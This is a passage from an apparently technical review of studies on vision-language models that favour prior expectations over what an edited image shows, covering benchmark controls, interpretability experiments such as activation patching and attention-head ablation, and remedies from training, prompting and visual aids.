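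Neither check fully settles the finding about size. Removing a larger object means repainting more pixels, whichever editor the researchers use, so a large removal may change a model's description partly because of the repainting itself. If repainting disturbs models more than people, the models will seem too sensitive to size. Repainting a patch of background as large as each removed object would show how much of the effect this explains. It may not be much, since the flips in Agarwal and colleagues' study hardly became more frequent as the removed objects got larger.

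### Real photographs and regenerated ones

When the original picture is also computer-generated, a model may fail because of artefacts from image generation. Lan and colleagues tested this for the SABRE-Prior cases in which objects have an unusual number of parts, such as a chair with five legs. They made 20 more cases from real photographs. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 6 of these correctly (30%), compared with 26 of the 100 generated cases. They conclude that artefacts are not the main source of difficulty.

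Twenty cases are too few to establish that. The exact 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 20 is about 12% to 54%, so the real photographs could be twice as easy or twice as hard as the generated pictures.

A larger sample would still not show whether the editing tool affects the scores, because both sets contain edited images. An artefact around the fifth leg could lower both scores equally. The comparison also used only one model, the same one that had filtered the test. If the cases based on photographs went through the same filter, both scores partly reflect how strict the filter was.

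Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, compared how models did on ordinary images, such as a peacock with two legs, and altered ones, such as a peacock with three. They used Gemini to generate or regenerate the ordinary images too, instead of using real photographs, and put both kinds through the same checks. Traces that Gemini leaves in every picture therefore can't explain why a model does worse on the altered ones.

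As an invented example, suppose a model counts legs correctly in 95% of real photographs, 88% of Gemini's images of ordinary animals and 50% of its images of animals altered to have an unusual number of legs. If we compared the altered images only with real photographs, we would attribute a drop of 45 percentage points to the unusual number of legs, but 7 of those points come from using generated images.

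Wang and colleagues' human check is also stricter than Agarwal and colleagues'. Two annotators labelled each image independently, without knowing the intended label, and Wang and colleagues kept the image only if both chose that label and found the quality acceptable. So if an annotator sees three legs where the instructions called for four, the image is rejected, whereas an annotator who is shown the answer "four" might let it pass.

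Gemini was trained on many images of two-legged peacocks, so it may draw the third leg less convincingly. An annotator can count a badly attached leg correctly, but the model being tested may not recognise it as a leg. Regenerating the ordinary image can't reproduce this flaw, because that image has no third leg, so the two images still differ.

### Controls for a sound test

A test of whether models notice a missing surfboard would need several versions of its photographs. The percentages in this table are invented.

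| Image | Correct answer | Model answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Original with the surfboard | Yes | 97% |
| Same photograph, with a patch of sand repainted | Yes | 95% |
| Surfboard removed | No | 30% |
| Similar beach that never had a surfboard, with a patch of sand repainted | No | 6% |

The repainted patches should be as large as the surfboard and made with the same editor. In this example, repainting alone lowers the model's score by two points when the surfboard is there, and the model reports a surfboard on 6% of repainted beaches that never had one. Repainting therefore can't explain most of the 30%. The remaining 24 points could come from traces of the surfboard or from the rest of the scene, since beaches with surfboards also tend to have surfers.

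A second editor helps separate these explanations, since it would leave different traces in the same scene. If the rate stays near 30%, traces are a less likely explanation. People who haven't seen the originals can also guess what is missing from the edited images. If they say "a surfboard" because of the surfer, the clue comes from the rest of the scene, but if they point to a shadow left on the sand, the image needs repair.

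The people who check the answers should not know the intended answer. They should check every edit or a random sample, in addition to any sample of questions a model got wrong. If they remove faulty edits only where one model failed, the faulty edits that other models get wrong stay in the test and lower those models' scores.

The tester should also run each model more than once on the same unedited image and use large enough control groups. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 30% and 40% accuracy requires about 350 images in each group.

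## How models settle a conflict between image and expectation

Developers publish the weights of many vision-language models, so researchers can compare a model's internal activations for an edited pair of images as well as its answers. If only the colour of a strawberry was edited and the question stays the same, any difference in the activations comes from the colour or from a trace of the edit.

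The language model inside a vision-language model is a stack of layers, about 25 to 50 in most of the models discussed here. Each token stands for a patch of the image or a word of the question, and at every layer it has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. Each layer has several attention heads, which copy information from one token's state to another's, and a small network called an MLP, which then processes each token's state separately. The model computes the first word of its answer from the last token's final state, so information from the image must reach that token to affect the word.

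Activation patching tests which hidden states affect a model's answer. Researchers run the model on the blue strawberry, save its hidden states, then run it on the red one and overwrite some of the states with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", the saved states carried enough information about the colour to determine the answer. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) uses edited copies of an image for these comparisons rather than images corrupted with random noise, which differ from what a model normally processes.

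### Visual CounterFact

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) built the Visual CounterFact dataset for *Pixels Versus Priors*, and several later studies also use it. They listed objects with a typical colour, partly from a survey in which at least 30% of participants named that colour, and collected a photograph of each object on a white background. To choose a new colour, they asked the model LLaVA-Next which colours the object was likely to have and picked one of the five least likely. To recolour the object, they outlined it with a segmentation model and used a program to shift its hue, which kept the texture and shading and involved no inpainting.

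For size, the researchers chose objects whose real sizes differ by at least a factor of ten, such as a strawberry and a fly, and resized them so that the fly was bigger. They aligned both on a dashed line so that the fly wouldn't look big merely because it was closer. The dataset has 575 image pairs for colour and 877 for size.

Three 7B models correctly answered 82–94% of questions about what an altered image showed, such as "What color is this strawberry?" On general-knowledge questions about colour, such as "What color are most strawberries?", they scored 84–87% with the ordinary picture but only 38–47% with the altered one, because they often named the colour in the picture. They relied on the image when they should have used prior knowledge, which is the opposite of the error a model makes when it says a five-legged dog has four legs.

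To trace how the answer develops, Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the model's final output step to the last token's state at every layer, as though the model had stopped there. They report that predictions begin with the prior and shift to the image in the middle-to-late layers, but this describes LLaVA-Next better than the other two models. On "most" questions about recoloured objects, the initially less probable answer overtook the other in 58% of cases for LLaVA-Next, 25% for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro. When Janus-Pro did switch, it switched towards the prior more often than towards the image. On "this" questions, the models settled on the colour in the picture by the middle layers and rarely switched.

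### Steering an answer towards the image

Golovanevsky and colleagues then changed the answers by editing the hidden states directly:

1. They gave the model an altered picture with the "this" question and saved the last token's state at a given layer.
2. They did the same with the "most" question about the same picture.
3. They subtracted the "most" state from the "this" state and averaged the differences over the dataset. The result is a steering vector.
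4. While the model answered a question, they added the vector to the last token's state at four to nine consecutive layers.

In symbols, with h for the last token's state:

S = average(h_this − h_most)

h' = h + S

If a state had only two numbers, and the average state were (5, 1) for "this" and (2, 3) for "most", S would be the first average minus the second, or (3, −2). Adding S to a state of (2, 4) would give (5, 2). Subtracting S steers the model towards the prior.

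Averaged over the three models, steering changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from matching the prior to matching the image. These figures cover only cases where the model did not already give the desired answer. Steering in the other direction changed about 53% of colour answers and 42% of size answers.

The 92.5% does not show that steering corrects prior-following errors. The vector comes from two questions about the same picture, so it may mainly make a model treat a "most" question like a "this" question. There were also few prior-following errors to correct, since most wrong answers to "this" questions about colour named a similar colour, such as gold for orange.

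In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use. They computed their vectors from the difference between altered and ordinary pictures, then measured accuracy on 293 held-out colour questions. The best settings raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points from a baseline of 84–88%, depending on the model and method.

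### Heads that favour the image or the prior

A steering vector changes the whole state of a token, so it doesn't show which parts of the model are responsible. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) looked for the individual attention heads involved. Their main pictures come from WHOOPS!, a collection of deliberately absurd scenes, and are not paired with ordinary versions. For a picture of a wolf howling at the sun, GPT-4o wrote the unfinished sentence "The wolf is howling at the". Given only the text, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B continued it with "moon". When the pictures were included, LLaVA-NeXT ranked the usual word above the word that fitted the picture in 27% of cases. For Gemma3, the paper gives two different figures, 24% and 18%.

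The researchers applied the output step to each head's contribution to the last token and counted how often "moon" scored higher than "sun". They kept the 20 heads that most consistently favoured the usual word and the 20 that most consistently favoured the picture. Both groups were concentrated in the late layers. In LLaVA-NeXT, the heads favouring the picture directed about 60% of their attention to image tokens, compared with 28% for those favouring the usual word.

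They then multiplied the image attention of the first group by 1 − λ and the text attention of the second by 1 + λ, where λ sets the strength and direction of the change. LLaVA-NeXT then favored the usual word in up to 74% of cases, and Gemma3 in up to 83%. Reversing the change lowered LLaVA-NeXT's figure to 16%. Changing 100 random heads in the same way had little effect.

These heads clearly influence which of the two words ranks higher, but the strongest setting, λ = 3, is drastic. It multiplies the image attention by −2, so the heads subtract information about the picture. The usual word's average rank among all possible next words also fell from 3 to 31, so it can rank above "sun" and still not be what the model would write.

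Ortu and colleagues argue that the heads act specifically when image and expectation conflict, because switching off attention to the image in the heads that favour the picture did not change accuracy on POPE. But that control used λ = 1, which is much milder than the strongest setting in the main experiment.

The evidence that the heads matter beyond one dataset is better. When the researchers repeated the search on Visual CounterFact's colour images, they found 13 of the same 20 picture-favouring heads in LLaVA-NeXT and 14 of the same 20 in Gemma3. They also found 10 of the same 20 prior-favouring heads. LLaVA-NeXT has 1,024 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average.

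Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested whether such heads are necessary. They asked five models what colour "this strawberry here" is and what colour a strawberry "usually" is, showing the recoloured picture both times. They patched each head's output from one run into the other and selected the heads with the largest effects, 2.5–4.8% of the total. Then they set the output of the main group to zero at the last token. As a check, they repeated the search, changing the picture instead of the question. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed when they removed each set.

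| | Examples in main test | Heads found by changing the question: "usually" answers | Same heads: "here" answers | Heads found by changing the picture: "usually" answers | Same heads: "here" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 73 | 84.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 212 | 68.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 80 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 3.8 | 32.1 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 121 | 95.9 | 0.8 | 35.7 | 17.4 |
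| PaliGemma-10B | 177 | 88.7 | 1.7 | 25.7 | 1.8 |

Without the heads found by changing the question, the models mostly gave the colour in the picture, whichever question they received. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that models follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. On 17 to 33 WHOOPS! scenes per model, the same procedure found most of the same heads. It changed 38–59% of "usually" answers but only 4–14% of "here" answers.

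I think "default" is too strong. The search picked heads that respond to the question, so removing them may just erase the effect of the word "usually". Answers based on the image evidently depend on particular heads too. Removing the heads found by changing the picture reversed the pattern in three of the five models, where "here" answers changed more often than "usually" answers.

Models can also compensate when some of their attention heads are removed. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) found that the last token normally takes an object's identity directly from the image tokens. When that route was blocked, models could get the identity through the question's tokens and still answer correctly. So if an answer stays the same after some heads are removed, the model may still have relied on those heads before the removal.

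### Why priors win when models count

These studies seem to contradict the behavioural tests. The models tested by Vo and colleagues almost always gave the usual number of legs. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found a milder form of the problem in newer models. They made 554 pairs of pictures, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit edited to have four, and asked multiple-choice questions about the number of parts. Sixteen models averaged 91.6% on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, and 39.1% of their answers about altered pictures gave the usual count. The majority answer of 25 people was right for 97.5% of the altered pictures.

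Differences between models can't be the whole explanation. In Lietzow and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-VL-3B correctly named the colour of recoloured objects at least 86% of the time. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wang, 2026) evaluated the same model on 197 pairs from Vo and colleagues' test, where it counted correctly in only 6 of the altered pictures.

Larger models tend to follow the image more. In Alzahrani and colleagues' test, accuracy on altered pictures rose with size in every open-weight family except Gemma-3, though the best open-weight model, Gemma-4-31B, reached only 64.6%. For colour, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues report that InternVL2-8B favoured the image's answer in 58% of cases and the 26B version in 87%. Part of that gain may come from how the study matched colour words to tokens, because it also reports 83.6% accuracy for the 8B model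 on a subset of the same images.

Question wording matters a great deal if it changes what the user wants to know, as "this" and "most" do. Otherwise it seems to matter little:

- Across eight versions of the colour question, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that the same answer won 93.9% of the time.
- Zhou and colleagues replaced "How many legs does this animal have?" with "Count the legs of this animal." Qwen2.5-VL-3B had kept its original answer after the edit in 131 of the 138 cases it first got right, and with the new wording it did so in 120 of 132.
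- Alzahrani and colleagues replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" and found almost no change.

Size questions are an exception. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked which object was smaller instead of bigger, agreement fell to 48–54%, so the size results in Visual CounterFact are less reliable than those for colour.

The difference between colours and counts is a better explanation. A new colour covers the whole strawberry, while an extra leg is a small part of a dog, and the model has to find every leg to get the number right. Sun and colleagues also found, within one test, that models did far worse on counts than on objects with an unusual property such as a colour. Difficulty varies among counts as well. Alzahrani and colleagues found that accuracy on altered pictures fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Models gave the usual count for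 64–67% of pictures with parts removed, compared with 22–36% of those with parts added.

None of these studies changes both the colour and the number of parts on the same objects, which would be the cleanest comparison. Visual CounterFact also shows its objects on plain backgrounds, which may make them easier for models than a dog in a busy scene.

### Whether the correct answer is inside the model

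A wrong count could mean that the extra leg never registered in the hidden states, or that it registered but had too little influence on the answer. Zhou and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the count from the last token's state at each layer. In 49.8% of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B had given the usual count, and 62.5% for the 7B version, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the correct count a probability above 50%. Later layers favoured the usual count. In these errors the image therefore dominates first and the prior later, the reverse of the order Golovanevsky and colleagues described for colour.

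The count in the picture had little influence on the output. Zhou and colleagues copied the last token's state from the altered picture's run into the ordinary picture's run, one layer at a time. The scores hardly moved until about layer 21 of 36, then shifted sharply at layer 27. Even at the final layer, where the copied state fully determines the answer, the score of the altered count rose by only 0.301 relative to the usual count. The scores are logarithmic, so this increase multiplies the odds by about 1.35, which is far too little to change a confident answer of "four".

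Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tested ten models on colour, comparing correct answers with errors in which the model gave the expected colour instead of the one shown. The hidden states distinguished a blue banana from a yellow one about equally well in both groups, and probes read the colour with similar confidence. This is good evidence that the errors don't come from a failure to register the colour.

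The patching experiment adds less. Copying all the hidden states from the model's run on a yellow banana into its run on a blue one made 60–84% of answers switch to the usual colour, but those states came from a picture that did show a yellow banana, so the copying was much like swapping the pictures halfway through.

A probe can also find information that a model doesn't use, and simpler ways of reading a model's layers can mislead. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) applied the output step to the middle layers of three models and found that the correct answer ranked first in 68–91% of their POPE errors. However, it ranked first in 95–100% of the errors where the correct answer was "yes" and in under 5% of those where it was "no". The middle layers apparently produced "yes" almost regardless of the picture.

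*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) uses repeated sampling instead. On pictures that conflict with common sense, allowing eight attempts rather than one raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer by 15 to 22 percentage points. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had the visual evidence, but extra attempts also help a model that is guessing.

Directing more attention to the counted parts should help if the count is present but underused, but the measured gain is small. In Qwen3-VL-8B, Alzahrani and colleagues found 35% more attention on those parts when the answer was correct. When they increased attention to the parts in 14 models, using hand-marked locations and the best of 12 settings for each model, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average. Lack of attention at this stage therefore explains only a small share of the errors, at least as far as this method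 can correct it.

The studies of attention heads can't yet fill this gap, partly because of the examples they include. Lietzow and colleagues kept only the 73 to 212 examples, out of 467, where a model gave the picture's colour when the question used "here" and the usual colour when it used "usually". This excludes every case where the model wrongly gave the usual colour for a question about the picture. Their results explain how a model switches between two answers it can already give, but the heads involved may not be the ones that cause a wrong count.

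One could test this by removing the same heads while a model counts the legs of a five-legged dog. If the heads supply the usual number and the correct count is available, the answer should change from "four" to "five". If it changes to three or six, or stays at four, something else is causing the error.

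## Whether training, prompting or visual tools reduce the errors

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may have detected the fifth leg but not used that information, in which case a remedy only has to make the model use it. Otherwise, the model needs more training or a better view of the leg. Steering vectors, which change the hidden states directly, raised accuracy on recoloured objects by at most 3.8 points. Other researchers have retrained models, put worked examples in the prompt, changed how a model picks its next word, or added marks and close-ups to the picture.

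A model can score better on edited images without making better use of the image. A model trained on removals may learn to say "no" wherever it detects a smear, much as the models that Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned in 2019 may have learned to lower their counts. A model may also say "no" more often in general, which helps on any test of removed objects. To distinguish these causes, a tester can repaint a patch of sand beside a visible surfboard and ask whether there is a surfboard. A model that reacts to editing will say "no" only after the repainting, while one that is too inclined to say "no" will also do so for the original photograph.

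### Training on pairs of images

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, train models on edited pairs with a method called Cross-World On-Policy Distillation. They make the pairs in three steps:

1. Qwen3.8-27B receives a picture, a multiple-choice question and the correct answer. It picks a wrong option that a single local edit could make true, and writes the instruction for that edit.
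2. The editor Qwen-Image-3.0 carries out the instruction. It succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts, which took about 17 hours and cost about 643 RMB, or 0.13 RMB per attempt.
3. A vision-language model compares the two pictures and rejects poor edits. This left 2,959 pairs, of which 2,365 are for training and 594 for testing.

The prompt for the last step asks how faithfully the editor followed the instruction but doesn't include the question, so a faithful edit that leaves two defensible answers could pass.

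In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's probabilities. "On-policy" means that the student writes the answer itself and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each next word. In the main experiment, the teacher is a slowly updated copy of the student that also receives a short hint about the answer. Training minimises

L = D_A + D_B + λ · D_change

D_A and D_B measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's on the original and the edited image. D_change compares how much the two models' probabilities shift between the images, and λ sets its weight.

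Suppose an edit turns a blue surfboard red. The teacher's odds of "blue" against "red" fall from 9:1 on the original image to 1:9 on the edited one, a factor of 81. The student's odds fall from 3:2 to 1:1, a factor of only 1.5, so D_change is large. Suppose also that a prior doubles the teacher's odds of "blue" on both images, to 18:1 and 2:9. The factor is still 81, so the student doesn't learn this prior from D_change, though it still can from the other two terms.

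The table gives results for Qwen3.5-4B, in percent. The last column is the average of seven ordinary benchmarks.

| | Original right | Edited right | Both right | Ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.0 | 79.5 | 47.6 | 77.3 |
| Hinted teacher, original images only | 74.8 | 80.0 | 60.6 | 79.8 |
| Hinted teacher, both images, no D_change | 72.7 | 81.3 | 59.1 | 79.4 |
| Full method | 78.1 | 82.8 | 65.8 | 81.0 |

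Training without edited images produced 13 of the 18 points gained on pairs. Adding the edited images helped only when the student also had to match the teacher's shift between them. The full method scored 1.2 points higher on the ordinary benchmarks than the hinted teacher alone.

Before training, the model did much better on the edited images than on the originals, the opposite of what would happen if it answered from prior expectations instead of the image. A likely reason is that the planning model had to reject edits too small to see clearly, while many of the original questions concern fine details. The test is therefore weak evidence about how models handle images that contradict their expectations, such as a picture of a five-legged dog.

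The model's accuracy rose by 16 points on the unedited pictures and only 3 on the edited ones, so the model can't have improved mainly by spotting edits. The questions have four options, so a habit of saying "no" doesn't explain the gain either. Sun, Ji and colleagues also asked questions unrelated to the edit, on which a model that changed its answer whenever it detected editing would do badly. The trained model scored 73.6% on these, compared with 59.9% before training and 66.5% with the hinted teacher alone.

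The same editor made the training and test pairs, and it returns every picture at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which could mark a picture as edited. No test has yet used pairs from a different editor, in the original format, to show whether the gain depends on such traces. The shared pipeline also makes comparisons with larger models unfair, because those models had not trained on pairs of this kind. Kimi-K3 got both answers right for 50.0% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4.1 for 43.4%.

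The method helped less when a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, was the teacher. The student then got 55.4% of pairs right, compared with 49.5% after ordinary distillation from the same teacher. Its score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucinations and visual illusions, fell from 70.4% before training to 68.7%.

### Unlearning what the background suggests

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* describes a method, PURGE, that trains a model to stop inferring objects from their surroundings. It splits images into a set to retain and a set to forget. In the simplest case, the model learns to keep answering "yes" when the object is there and to stop answering "yes" when only its usual surroundings are. The most successful version of the training penalises each image in the forget set by an amount proportional to

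log(1 + (p_new / p_old)^β)

where p_old and p_new are the probabilities of the unwanted answer before and after the update, and β controls how sharply the penalty responds. With β = 1, the logarithm is 0.69 if nothing has changed and 0.10 once the unwanted answer is a tenth as likely.

The researchers built the two sets in three ways:

- PURGE-D blanks out either the background or the object, and a variant fills the gap by inpainting.
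- PURGE-H removes the object, questions the model about both versions, and puts its wrong answers in the forget set.
- PURGE-M sorts images without removing anything. It retains those that show the object without its usual surroundings, and forgets those that show the surroundings without the object.

When inpainting had removed the object from an image, the untrained model still reported it in 64.8% of cases. The rate fell to 15.8% with PURGE-D, 19.2% with PURGE-H and 22.5% with PURGE-M. The PURGE-M result is the most informative because its sorting requires no removals, so a learned habit of saying "no" to inpainted patches is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

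PURGE-M did not make LLaVA-1.6-7B or Qwen3-VL-8B answer "no" too often, which would also have lowered these rates because "no" is always correct in this test. On POPE's random setting, where half the correct answers are "yes", LLaVA-1.6-7B's share of "yes" answers rose from 37.3% to 48.1% after PURGE-M, and Qwen3-VL-8B's fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

The POPE scores are suspiciously high, however. After PURGE-M, Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with 99.2% of the official "yes" labels. Neuhaus and Hein found that 9.3% of those labels are wrong, so a model that answered from the pictures should agree with about 91% at most. PURGE trains on COCO, the source of POPE's pictures and labels, so the model may have learned how COCO images tend to be labelled, or seen some of the test images. The scores before PURGE also look low. LLaVA-1.6-7B scored 67.2%, while the older InstructBLIP scored 88.7% on the same setting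 in 2023. Newly labelled photographs from another collection would be a better test.

The training reportedly turned few correct answers into wrong ones. Of 4,000 POPE answers from LLaVA-1.6-7B, 940 went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. On MM-SpuBench, a test of misleading context, 464 of 2,400 answers improved and 18 got worse. These counts imply an accuracy of 78.3%, but another table gives 71.9% for what appears to be the same model. Most of the new errors involved small, distant or half-hidden objects, for which the surroundings had been a useful clue. The benchmarks all concern hallucination or misleading context, so they can't show whether the training harmed other skills, such as reading text.

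### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples can change a model's answers without retraining. Wang and colleagues put up to 32 pictures in the prompt, each with a question and its correct answer, before the picture the model had to judge. For example, pictures of a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, with their leg counts, might come before one of a three-legged peacock. The five tasks were counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming a traffic sign's shape, judging which way an object faces, and judging where one object is relative to another. The main test has 650 ordinary pictures and 510 altered ones.

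With 16 examples, all five models of roughly 30 billion parameters improved. Qwen3-VL-32B gained the least, from 69.9% to 79.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B the most, from 44.1% to 74.5%. In a closer analysis of the Qwen3-VL family, the 32B model gained 15.1 points on altered pictures but lost 1.6 on ordinary ones, while the 235B model gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. These uneven gains suggest that the examples taught more than the answer format, which should have helped equally on both kinds of picture.

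Counting remained difficult, although scores on animals with an unusual number of legs rose from 4.2% to 35.8% for Qwen3-VL-32B and from 21.3% to 70.1% for Gemma-4-31B. Some small models got worse. Qwen3.5-4B's score on the direction task fell from 64.2% to 22.3%, possibly because 16 pictures made the prompt too long for it.

Gains on one kind of conflict carry over poorly to others. The next table shows how well Qwen3-VL-32B counted legs, on ordinary and altered animals together, after 16 examples of different kinds.

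| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 32.1 |
| Counting animals' legs | 54.4 |
| Counting animals' legs, with the pictures blanked out | 28.4 |
| Counting plain shapes | 43.5 |
| Colours of animals | 34.6 |
| Colours of plain shapes | 20.2 |
| Shapes of traffic signs | 25.2 |

The examples of animal colours and sign shapes included pictures that break the usual pattern, yet they hardly helped or did harm. Seeing one kind of exception evidently doesn't make the model more careful about another. Counting plain shapes, which contradict no expectation about animals, produced half of the full gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from prompting the model to count.

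The rest may come from the model learning that odd animals are common in this test, since the examples were balanced between answers and, where possible, between ordinary and altered pictures. That would also explain why Qwen3-VL-32B lost 7.0 points on animals with the normal number of legs. Examples showing only ordinary animals would separate the two explanations. If they helped as much on the altered pictures, the improvement would come from better counting rather than from learning that odd animals are common.

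Spotting edits is a less likely cause, because Gemini produced the ordinary pictures too. In the direction task, every altered picture shows an object facing up or down and no ordinary picture does, so a model could improve on the altered ones just by giving those two answers more often.

Examples can't give a model an ability it lacks. When Qwen3-VL had to count 8 to 16 plain shapes, a task where no prior interferes, the effect of examples varied with the number of shapes, and for some numbers accuracy fell.

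In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues used a tool that assigns words to image tokens, and blocked the tokens it labelled with the animal's name, such as "peacock". Without examples, Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on leg counting rose from 32.1% to 46.3%, whereas blocking the same number of random tokens lowered it to 28.2%. The animal's identity was therefore causing some of the errors. Blocking the name tokens lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points on ordinary animals, where the usual number of legs is correct.

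The researchers also tried stating the usual fact just before the question, much as PriVE-Bench does. Without examples, this lowered leg-counting accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%, but adding 16 examples still raised it to 51.0%. Examples can therefore outweigh the reminder, which seems to lower scores only modestly, at least for this model on this task.

### Contrasting two predictions and marking regions

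Visual contrastive decoding changes how a model picks its next word. The model scores the possible words twice, once with the real picture and once with a distorted copy, usually one covered in noise. The method then favours words that score better with the clear picture:

adjusted score = (1 + α) · s(clear) − α · s(distorted)

α sets the strength of the contrast. Suppose "four" scores 5 with either picture, while "five" scores 4 with the clear one and 2 with the distorted one. With α = 1, "four" stays at 5 and "five" rises to 6, so the answer becomes "five". If the extra leg has no effect on the scores, there is nothing to amplify.

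Set-of-Mark alters the image given to the model. A program divides the image into regions and draws a label, such as a number, on each one so that the model can tell them apart and refer to them.

Lan, Sun and colleagues tried both methods on SABRE-Prior with Qwen 3.5 27B. The figures are the percentage of cases answered correctly in each subset of 100.

| | Context | Texture | Attribute | Language Elicitation | Average |
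|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 3 | 46 | 14 | 29 | 23.0 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 1 | 34 | 16 | 27 | 19.5 |
| Set-of-Mark | 6 | 24 | 12 | 25 | 16.8 |

The average scores fell almost entirely because of Texture, the subset with objects such as a furry mug. On the other three subsets, no score changed by more than four cases, which could easily be chance, so the methods made no clear difference there. Set-of-Mark clearly lowered the score on Texture, perhaps because labels drawn over a surface hide the material the question is about.

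The methods may also have changed how readily the model says "yes". Each Texture case requires two "yes" and two "no" answers, so a shift in either direction can lower the score. Separate results for the four questions would show such a shift. Neither method involves training, so the model can't have learned to spot edits from them. The trial covers only one model, on questions that another model had failed, and both methods might do better on ordinary pictures.

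### Boxes, close-ups and a second picture

Sun, Tu and colleagues tested simpler aids on PriVE-Bench in an extension called PriVE-Tools. A box or contour marks the relevant region, a crop enlarges it, and a zoom panel shows an enlargement beside the whole picture. None of these aids includes text or reveals the answer. In a separate condition, the model receives both the original and the altered picture.

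The table shows the change in percentage points compared with the altered picture alone. The closed models are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the six open models come from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma-3 families. "Prior" means prior-following errors, and "other" means unclear or noncommittal answers.

| | Closed: correct | Closed: prior | Closed: other | Open: correct | Open: prior | Open: other |
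|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop | +7.3 | −6.9 | −0.4 | −3.6 | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| Zoom panel | +8.0 | −7.5 | −0.4 | −3.0 | +1.1 | +1.9 |
| Box (not all domains) | +5.5 | −5.6 | +0.2 | −6.1 | +2.9 | +3.2 |
| Contour (brain scans only) | +14.3 | −13.1 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −5.4 | +6.2 |
| Outline (counting only) | +0.7 | −2.7 | +2.1 | −6.5 | +4.6 | +1.9 |
| Original picture as well | +4.3 | −5.0 | +0.7 | +5.2 | −7.2 | +2.0 |

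Close-ups helped both closed models, improving GPT-5's score by at most 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by at most 11.8. They had no effect on the open models or made their results worse. Two models are too few to show that closed models in general make better use of close-ups, and both are now old.

Reducing prior-following errors doesn't always improve accuracy. Cropping reduced these errors by 2.8 points for InternVL3.5-38B, but accuracy also fell by 5.7 points because the model gave more unclear answers. When Qwen3-VL-8B received both pictures for the counting questions, its prior-following errors fell by 23.6 points, its unclear answers rose by 24.1 points, and its accuracy hardly changed.

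Crops worked best on common objects with an unusual property, raising average accuracy across all eight models by 4.4 points. On counting questions, even the best of the close-ups and boxes lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, which suggests that enlarging details such as the bird's third wing was not enough to correct the models' counting errors.

These results are probably better than a working system would achieve, because the researchers placed the boxes and crops around regions they already knew to be relevant, whereas a real system would first have to find them. A close-up can also hint that something in it is odd. The comparison covers only altered pictures, so a model that became more likely to report oddities would score higher even if its perception had not improved. Testing the same crop from the unaltered picture would reveal this, because such a model would then report a third wing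 on a normal bird.

Showing the original image alongside the edited one was the only aid that helped the open models on average, but it changes the task. The model can look for a difference between two pictures, which is easier than noticing that a single picture is unusual. Someone asking about a photograph also rarely has an unaltered copy. A fair control would pair the original with a copy in which the editor has repainted a patch without changing the answer. If a model reports a change in that control, it is responding to the presence of a second picture or to traces of the editing.
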